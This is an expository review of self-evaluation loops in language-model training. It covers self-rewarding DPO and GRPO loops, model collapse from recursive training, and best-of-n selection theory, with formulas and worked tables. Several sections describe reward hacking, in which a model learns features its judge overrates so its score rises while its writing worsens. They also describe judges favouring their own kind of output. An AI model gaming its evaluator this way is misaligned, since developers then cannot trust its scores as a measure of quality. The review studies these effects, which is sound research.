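# Whether self-evaluation loops stabilise an AI model's taste or make it drift and degenerate

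## What a self-evaluation loop is and what counts as stable taste

A self-evaluation loop is any process in which a language model's judgments of its own output shape its later output. Developers build such loops because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask of language models, such as stories and advice, has no single correct answer. A model that keeps acting on its own judgments might settle into steady preferences, which could lead to good work or dull work, or its preferences might keep changing.

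In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind for short fiction. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote eight stories for each prompt. A copy of the model, frozen before training, then compared the stories in pairs. Each story's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the winners and less likely to write stories like the losers. This cycle repeated for over a thousand steps. People wrote the criteria beforehand and rated the results afterwards, but no human ranked the training stories.

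In this loop, the same model writes the stories and ranks them. Its taste is how it tends to rank or choose among works when no external test settles which is better. Researchers can measure this by showing the model many pairs of stories and recording which one it picks from each. Under this definition, a model can have taste whether or not it enjoys anything, and its picks need not be good.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad under an explicit list of criteria (craft, coherence, fit to the brief), with the majority vote of at least three human experts as the right answer. This makes taste a kind of accuracy, which suits a benchmark but suits the study of loops less well. A model with perfectly steady preferences that experts reject would count as having bad taste, and the measure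 would not show that its preferences were steady. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is closer to the dispositional sense, because its test pairs leave out texts with objective flaws, so a judge has to choose on style and creative quality alone.

A model can be better at judging writing than at producing it. Motwani and colleagues measure this difference as the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the text a model selects from several of its own drafts, minus the average quality of a single draft. A self-evaluation loop relies on this gap to improve the model. If the gap is zero, the model's selections are no better than its ordinary output, and it has nothing to learn from training on them. Measuring the gap requires an outside standard of quality. For stories, Motwani and colleagues used the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, so the measured gap depends on that model's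 taste.

### How a model judges

A language model used as a judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate texts. The prompt contains the task, one or more texts and usually some criteria. The model either gives each text a numerical score on its own (absolute scoring) or picks one of two texts (pairwise scoring), often with reasons.

These methods can disagree about the same texts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give text A a five and text B a four, yet not pick A when it sees them side by side. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A model's taste is therefore not always a single ranking that any method would recover, and a study that tracks scores may report a change that a study of choices would miss.

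A rubric is a checklist of criteria the judge uses to decide what counts as good work. One criterion for fiction is whether the story has a clear plot structure. The story-writing loop starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion has half the weight in the reward, and the older ones share the rest.

Humans wrote that rubric, so it is an anchor, meaning information from outside the loop that constrains the loop. Human-written examples and checkable answers are anchors too. The frozen copy that does the judging is useful because it doesn't change, but it isn't an anchor, since it adds no information that the model didn't have when training began.

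### Three loops

The mildest loops run when the model is used and don't change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call this family inference refinement. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n outputs and keeps the one it ranks highest. In a revision loop, it drafts a text, criticises the draft, rewrites it, and repeats. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2023 method Self-Refine with formalising the revision loop, and identifies circularity as the loop's main difficulty, since a critic that misses the same flaws as the writer will not point them out.

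Only the text changes between rounds of revision, and the judge reads each new draft with the same weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) observes that refined outputs disappear when the episode ends. Their effects last only if someone later trains a model on them.

In self-reward training, the model scores or compares its own outputs, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to favour those that did well, so the effects of self-evaluation last. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes ordinary preference training as largely about style and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. Self-reward training shapes these same aspects of writing, but it uses the model's preferences instead of human ones.

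Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of two training methods that recur in this literature. It uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that each update raises the probability of the preferred text, lowers that of the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The method also limits how far the new model moves from a reference model, which is usually a copy from before the training.

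*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical problems. The method compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt, then makes above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less probable. In the story-writing loop, which uses a variant of GRPO, a story that wins six of its seven comparisons earns a reward of 0.86. The group average is 0.5, so the story's reward counts as 0.36 in training.

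Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the mean win rate within a group is always one half, whether the eight stories are superb or terrible. The average reward therefore cannot show whether the writing is getting better, although the reward can still steer the writer.

In self-reward training, the judge may be frozen, so that only the writer changes between rounds, or updated along with the writer. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard design for an updated judge. The researchers began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it on seed data of 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

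Each round of their loop then runs as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. It does this three times and averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. If their scores tie, the pair drops out.
5. DPO produces a new model, which is both writer and judge in the next round.

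The seed data and the rubric are the obvious anchors. Claude 2, a model from another company, is a less obvious outside influence. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare saved versions of the model and decide when to stop training. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because each round has a different judge, so a rising average could mean better answers or a more lenient judge.

Sharing weights between writer and judge also risks self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own work, or work like it, higher than outside raters do. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that model judges can favour models similar to themselves. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a self-confirming loop, in which the writer's and judge's errors coincide and training reinforces both.

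The remaining loop is repeated training on a model's own outputs. A model generates text, and its successor trains on that text and then generates the training text for the next successor. The weights and the training data both change in every generation. The basic version has no judge, so it is a self-evaluation loop only as a limiting case, but it shows the effect of repetition without judgment. The known danger is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over the generations. If developers keep only the outputs that the current model rates highly, the loop has a judge that changes with each generation.

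### Four outcomes

People use "stable" to mean either that a model's preferences stay the same or that its work stays good. A self-evaluation loop can produce either without the other, so there are four outcomes to distinguish.

A loop can end up stable and good. The model's preferences settle, its work remains varied, and outside readers continue to rate it well.

A model's taste can also end up stable but narrow or poor. For example, a model might reliably prefer stories that end in quiet reconciliation and, after enough training, write nothing else. This is lock-in, a term that covers any settling of preferences or outputs, good or bad. Chen and colleagues describe a troubling version called frame lock-in, in which a loop is grounded, diverse and stable but pursues an objective that is no longer the right one. Measurements the loop already tracks, such as the spread of its outputs, can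 reveal narrowing but not a wrong objective, which can only be detected using criteria from outside the loop.

Drift means that preferences or outputs keep moving away from where they began. Whether it is harmful depends on where it leads. We would expect a human writer with good judgment, for example, to change their taste after the first draft.

Degeneration is a fall in quality by a standard outside the loop, such as human ratings or correct answers. It can happen even if the judge never changes. A model trained to write stories can learn to produce more and more of the features the judge overrates, such as flowery description, so that its score rises while the stories get worse. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

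### Why agreeing with oneself proves little

A judge that gives the same verdict when asked the same thing twice does not necessarily have settled or trustworthy taste. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give the example of a judge that always picks whichever text comes first. It would agree with itself perfectly while ignoring what the texts contain. Real judges show milder forms of this bias. Among the 21 tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet their choices leaned towards one position by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively.

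Even agreement with experts can mislead if the test is badly designed. In a pilot of 250 pairs, Wu and colleagues found that the experts' preferred item was listed first 95.6% of the time. A model that always chose the first item would therefore have matched the experts on 95.6% of pairs and agreed perfectly with itself, without having any taste. They have since built a tool that randomises the order.

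It seems easy for a model to judge writing consistently but poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B score each response three times. The three scores were identical for 97.3% of items, but their correlation with human ratings was only 0.156 on writing tasks, compared with 0.592 on factual questions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states the general proposition that a judge's reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

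Repeating the scoring does not help either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that this only "sharpens a biased estimate". It also attributes 38 to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A developer can therefore make a model agree with itself more by lowering the temperature, without improving its judgment.

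### What a study can track

Researchers can track a loop by recording the judge's choices on a fixed set of pairs, the variety of the outputs, and ratings from people outside the loop.

The fixed pairs test whether taste changes. The researcher shows the judge the same pairs before training and after each round, in both orders, and counts the choices that change. A frozen judge will pass this test because it stays the same, apart from random variation in sampling. In that case, it is more informative to test the trained writer on the pairs, because its own preferences may have changed even though the loop never uses them.

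The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability more widely over possible outputs. A model that chooses among four story openings with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it later chooses one opening 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, its entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. In the story-writing experiments, Motwani and colleagues report that the ratio of final to initial entropy was 0.93 with their changing rubric and 0.73 with a fixed rubric that used absolute scores.

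However, entropy can stay the same while a model's taste drifts. Suppose the model switches from choosing one opening 97% of the time to choosing a different one 97% of the time. Its entropy is still 0.24 bits, but the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, which measures how far apart they are, is about 6.3 bits. Many training methods penalise KL divergence from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say this keeps the writer near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and preserves variety. The standard form of the story-writing loop has no such penalty.

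Outside ratings are the only one of these measures that directly assesses quality. In the fiction study, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

| Outcome | Choices on fixed pairs | Variety of outputs | Outside ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and good | Settle | Holds | Hold or rise |
| Stable but narrow or poor | Settle | Low if narrow | Low if poor; may look fine if only narrow |
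| Drifting | Keep changing, or the outputs do | Can go either way | Can go either way |
| Degenerate | May settle or change | Often falls | Fall |

No single column separates all four rows. Outside ratings are especially poor at detecting narrow work, because a reader who sees one story at a time cannot notice that the other 499 have the same ending. They are also noisy. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert readers of creative writing reached only moderate agreement, about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With that much disagreement, a slow decline could go unnoticed for several rounds.

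## Theory: training on one's own outputs without selection

A judge may narrow a model's writing in a self-evaluation loop, but retraining a model on its own outputs can also narrow them without any selection. The effect of a judge therefore has to be measured against the effect of retraining alone, which is well understood in simple mathematical cases. Variety falls, rare outputs disappear first, and what remains depends partly on chance. Keeping the original data in the training set limits these effects.

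### The Gaussian example

The simplest generative model to study is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose it describes the average sentence length of stories. A researcher fits the distribution to the averages from n stories, draws n new values from the fit, fits a new distribution to those values, and repeats. Each round is called a generation.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too low. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), the estimate from n samples is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% is left after 100 generations (0.99^100).

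Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while the variance of a typical run shrinks. For n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the corrected estimate, and about 13% with the uncorrected one. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also reports that biased estimates make the loss of diversity worse.

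The mean also moves, in random steps that get smaller as the variance shrinks. In the 25 runs that Suresh and colleagues plotted from the same starting point, the spread always went to zero, but the means settled in different places. In the terms used for taste, each run drifts and then locks in at a point determined by chance.

This process is slow when samples are large, because the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. A model that trains on a million samples each time would need something like a million generations. If real models degrade within five or ten, something else must be contributing.

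### Why rare outputs disappear first

Suppose exactly one story in a corpus of 10,000 is told backwards. A model learns the frequency of every style perfectly and writes 10,000 new stories. The chance that none of them is told backwards is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained on those stories, gives the style a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. A style that makes up 1% of the corpus has practically no chance of vanishing in one generation.

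*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that styles keep dropping out until only one is left. Each style's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original corpus, so the backwards story has one chance in 10,000.

Suresh and colleagues worked out how long a rare item lasts. If it occurs λ times in the original corpus, the chance that it is still present after k generations is about 1 − exp(−λg), where g is a number between 1/k and 3/k. For a large corpus this gives:

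| Occurrences in the original corpus | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |

The size of the corpus hardly matters here. Adding a million ordinary stories does nothing for a style that still occurs only once.

The expected share of every style stays the same from one generation to the next, so this process does not inherently favour common styles. A rare style that survives may become more common. Rare styles are at risk only because random variation can eliminate them, after which they cannot return.

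A real language model doesn't store a table of styles. It can combine features it has never seen together, so it may recover a style missing from its training data. It also makes errors that the simple example leaves out, because it may be unable to represent the true distribution or training may find a poor fit. Shumailov and colleagues point out that such errors can add outputs that the original data would never have produced.

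### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of the original data (a token is a word or part of one), the model generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. Each later generation trained on the dataset produced by the one before it. They ran each experiment five times and measured perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

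Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations received no original data, performance worsened by what the researchers describe as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. In their best-known example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with Revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made performance worse, doubling the perplexity.

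The jackrabbit example is more dramatic than the average result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that in the 2023 version of the work, perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above that of the first model.

The experiment also involved some selection, although no judge read the text. The models generated it with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the synthetic text over-represented outputs that were already likely under each model.

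In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) directly varied this preference for typical outputs. They trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, on handwritten digits. They trained each new generation of models from scratch and measured quality as precision (how realistic the generated images are) and diversity as recall (how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover).

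With plain sampling, quality and diversity both fell within five generations. Cross-hatched marks spread over the faces, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When sampling favoured typical images, quality held up or improved, but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed readable, but the models ended up producing only one version of each.

If each generation in the Gaussian example favours typical outputs by sampling with 90% of the fitted variance, the expected variance falls to about 35% of the original after ten generations, whatever the sample size. Random sampling error alone takes about 100 generations to do the same at n = 100, and longer with larger samples. A slight preference for typical outputs, which most text and image generators have by default, could explain why experiments show narrowing much sooner than sampling error alone would predict.

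Alemohammad and colleagues also tried adding real data. Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline in quality and diversity but did not stop it. With enough fresh real data in each generation, quality and diversity did not decline over time, and the results stopped depending on how good the first model was.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the first experiments, synthetic data mostly replaced the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied the effect of instead adding each generation's outputs to the original data and all earlier outputs.

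Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. The first model trains on T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². In each later round, the latest model relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. The proof assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and that T is at least d + 2. The first model's expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then

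σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If new data replace old data, the squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² times the first model's squared error. The multiplier after n rounds is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first model's with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

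If each round replaces all earlier data with a larger synthetic dataset, the multiplier after n rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This is only about 5.2 after 100 rounds, but it grows without limit, so training on more data isn't enough by itself.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on very short children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to them. A fixed body of text from outside the loop protected the models, and it did not need to be written by humans, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

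Their image results were less reassuring. Models that generate faces did much better with accumulated data than with replaced data, but the error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Average error can stay bounded while details like these disappear, because rare features contribute little to an average.

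Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one of the face experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because the error had stopped growing. The first definition is more useful to someone reading the model's work, because a model that gets worse and stays worse has degenerated even if it has also stabilised.

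Schaeffer and colleagues argue that full replacement is unrealistic, since developers training on web text don't delete everything from earlier years. This is convincing for pretraining, the initial training on huge text collections, but less so for a deliberate self-training loop, where a developer may well train each round only on the newest outputs.

### How much real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer studied a data mixture closer to that of the web. In their Gaussian model, each round adds a batch of real and generated samples with no labels to tell them apart, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. They prove that the estimates converge to the true distribution whenever the real share of new data stays above some fixed positive level, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero, if slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/ln(t + 2) in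 round t is enough, but 1/√t is not.

However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error in the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, the error falls much more slowly. To halve the squared error, the total data must grow 32-fold when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵-fold when 99% is. At 90%, the error also rises by 25% before it begins to fall.

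*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) models a choice among a finite list of outcomes, so it can represent the loss of a single rare style, which a Gaussian cannot. It assumes a small training error that persists in every round. Its guarantee requires the ratio of human to synthetic data, multiplied by the probability of the rarest outcome, to exceed that error. Otherwise the human data may be too weak to keep the rarest outcome present. If the training error is 0.001 and the rarest style has a probability of 0.0001, this condition alone requires more than ten human examples for every synthetic one.

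Their full guarantee requires far more, over 20,000 to one if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1% and the model samples at its ordinary temperature. That figure is probably much too pessimistic, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Without training error, their own equation converges at that temperature with any positive share of human data, which agrees with Turgeman and Tirer. The more useful result is that rarer styles need more outside data to protect them.

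Experiments have not established a single threshold either. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained on 90% fresh data in each generation remained stable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a small share of synthetic data did significant harm in some cases, and mixing in real data reduced or prevented collapse in others.

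In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained language models in stages. At each stage they added a fixed amount of human text and regenerated all the earlier text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. With fewer than six stages, they could not reliably observe collapse. They found that a fine-tuned model was much more confident about its own text than about unseen text. When training left out the tokens the model already predicted with high confidence, models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

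### From new work to copies

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens in the early generations, long before the variance reaches zero. The researchers started with 32,768 small photographs of animals and vehicles and repeatedly trained diffusion models on the models' own images. For each generated image, they measured the distance to the most similar image in that generation's training set. The first models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy their training images.

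The number of training images never changed, but the images became more alike. They formed many tight clusters, while the overall range they covered stayed about the same. The entropy of the training set fell, and it closely tracked the models' ability to produce something new, with a correlation of 0.91 between entropy and the logarithm of the distance measure. Variance was a much weaker predictor. In fiction, the equivalent would be a model that could still write romance, horror and comedy but used only a few plots in each, so counting genres would not reveal the change.

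Shi and colleagues leave open why entropy falls in the experiment. Repeated learning does not always degrade what it passes on. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which generations of learners settle on a structured dataset. Real language models are not linear, so this proves only that a loop can settle on something orderly.

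### Losing a style that nobody dislikes

An unusual style can therefore disappear from a model's writing without any judge rejecting it. The loss doesn't depend on quality, so a brilliant narrative voice is as vulnerable as an equally rare grammatical mistake. Early generations may even look more polished, because odd errors disappear along with odd successes.

These results concern what a model writes, and its taste in choosing between texts may not change as much. A model that no longer writes stories in the second person might still pick one over a conventional story if shown both. Inside a self-evaluation loop, though, the judge only sees what the writer produces. With eight drafts per prompt, as in the story-writing loop of Motwani and colleagues, a style with a 1% chance of appearing in any one draft would appear in only about 8% of groups, and even a judge that strongly preferred it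 could not reward it in the rest. If the style's probability fell to 0.1%, it would appear in fewer than 1% of groups.

If outputs narrow after several rounds of self-reward training, some of the narrowing might have happened without the judge. A researcher can check by training a second copy of the model on the same number of outputs, chosen at random, and only the difference between the two copies is evidence about the judge's taste.

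## Theory: selection by a fixed judge and by the model itself

Retraining on a model's own outputs removes variety slowly and in a random direction. Adding a judge gives the process a direction and usually speeds it up. In a single round, the number of drafts determines how far the output moves, and the judge determines whether it gets better. Over many rounds, even a slight preference can eliminate every alternative. If the model's preferences change along with its writing, this can happen in only a few rounds.

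### One round of selection

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A draft's rank u is the fraction of the model's output for that prompt that the judge would score lower, so a single draft is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The winner of n drafts has rank u with probability density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n drafts can win and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. With 16 drafts, half of all winners come from the top 4% of what the model would write.

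The KL divergence between the selected output and the ordinary output is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the winners. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. The formula depends only on n, so a judge that gave every possible story a fixed but arbitrary score would move the output just as far as a judge with excellent taste.

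*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had often quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n drafts, which is normally true of stories.

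Whether the output gets better depends on how quality varies with the judge's score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected quality of the highest-scoring of n drafts as the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1), where Q(u) is the average true quality of drafts at rank u. In the simplest case, the judge's scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A draft that scores z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises expected quality by 1.77ρ standard deviations.

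| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | Expected gain in quality | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03ρ | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77ρ | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51ρ | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24ρ | 1.62 |

The gains slow down quickly. Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much computation but does not quite double the improvement. A weak judge improves quality only a little at any n. With LLaMA-3-8B's correlation of 0.156 on writing tasks, choosing from 16 drafts would improve quality by about 0.28 standard deviations, if the same correlation held among drafts for a single prompt.

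The judge would rate the selected story much more favourably than an outside reader would. Beirami and colleagues show that an output selected from n drafts beats a fresh draft on the judge's score at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 drafts. In the normal model with ρ = 0.5, an outside reader who always recognised the better story would prefer the selected one only about 74% of the time.

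Measuring quality in standard deviations assumes that a story's quality can be expressed as a number. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question this for open-ended work such as creative writing, where people usually only compare pieces. They argue that the share of comparisons won is a more meaningful measure for such work. They prove that best-of-n selection is optimal by this measure if the judge mostly agrees with the true preferences on typical pairs of outputs and the developer chooses n well.

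### When a high score stops indicating quality

The choice of n matters because selection can also reduce quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n selection suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and Sriraman and Block find the same when the goal is to win comparisons. The judge's score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest score favours both good stories and stories the judge greatly overrates. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the judge makes very large errors.

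Suppose 10% of a model's story drafts are good, and being good adds one point to a draft's score. The judge's errors are typically about one point. The table shows the chance that a draft with a given score is good, for three kinds of error.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace (large errors become rarer exponentially) | 23% | 23% |
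| Heavy-tailed (density falls as the 3.5th power of the error) | 20% | 11% |

A score of 5 requires an error of 4 if the story is good and 5 if it is ordinary. With normal errors, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the story is probably good. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 4 is only about twice as likely. At a score of 50, heavy-tailed errors of 49 and 50 are almost equally likely, so the score gives almost no information about the story. The chance that it is good returns to nearly 10%, and selection has changed the text while hardly improving it.

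In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the model's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. Gui and colleagues prove a version for quality with a fixed maximum. The quality of the selected output moves towards that maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

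A higher correlation between score and quality delays the fall in quality but does not prevent it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 drafts at six different correlations. When the errors had heavy tails (a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), quality rose and then fell at all six. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to a normal distribution, quality was still rising at 512 drafts. Their theory predicts that it would also fall in this case, but only with far more drafts.

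Normal errors can also cause trouble if the judge is less consistent about bad work than about good work. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse right and wrong answers whose scores follow two different normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, selection helps at small n and fails at large n. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

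n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

The same calculation could apply to restrained and overwritten stories, if a judge finds some overwritten stories dreadful and others dazzling. Suppose restrained stories score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 drafts if the standard deviation for overwritten stories is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A modest difference in the spread of scores therefore determines whether selection is safe at practical values of n. Ordinary accuracy figures may not show this difference, because they average over all outputs while selection uses only the top. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, selection did harm even though the judge's rank accuracy was 0.83.

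No one knows how heavy the tails are when a language model judges fiction. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to score text) and found that their score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, but they warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Independence seems least likely when the same model writes and judges, because it can make the same errors in both roles. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Neither study tested judgments of literary quality.

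Self-reward training often uses few drafts per prompt, such as the four in Yuan and colleagues' loop, but repeated rounds can still select extreme outputs. Suppose a judge with fixed, noiseless scores picks the best of four drafts, and the next model learns to write exactly like the winners. A second-round winner is then the best of four outputs that were each the best of four, which is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original model. Five rounds are equivalent to choosing from 1,024 drafts, and ten rounds from about a million.

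### Repeating the same taste

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse the long-run effect of this repetition in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case is people choosing their favourite of several generated images, with the chosen images then used as training data. The mathematics also applies to a frozen judge, because it only requires the chooser's taste to stay the same.

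In each round, the model produces K outputs and the judge picks one. The judge has a fixed reward r(x) for each output x, and picks output x_k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which better outputs usually win but not always. The next model learns the distribution of the winners exactly. If p(x) is the current probability of x, the new probability is

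p′(x) = p(x) · E[K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x_2)) + … + e^(r(x_K)))],

where E averages over K − 1 competitors drawn from the current model. The factor after p(x) is above 1 for outputs that win more than their share and below 1 for the others. It can never exceed K, so choosing from small groups slows the process down.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, so it keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. These outputs differ only in ways that don't affect the judge's score. For example, if two styles tie for the highest reward and start with shares of 10% and 30%, they end with 25% and 75%.

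A small example shows how little preference this takes. A model writes in two styles, A and B, equally often. The judge sees two stories at a time and prefers A to B 60% of the time. If p is the share of A, both stories are in style A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of A among the winners is therefore

p′ = p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p² + 1.2p(1 − p).

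| Round | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 14 | 95% | 5% |
| 22 | 99% | 1% |

A stronger preference speeds this up but doesn't change the outcome. If style A wins 90% of mixed pairs, its share passes 95% in three rounds, compared with about 150 rounds if it wins 51%. Without a judge, only chance could eliminate either style.

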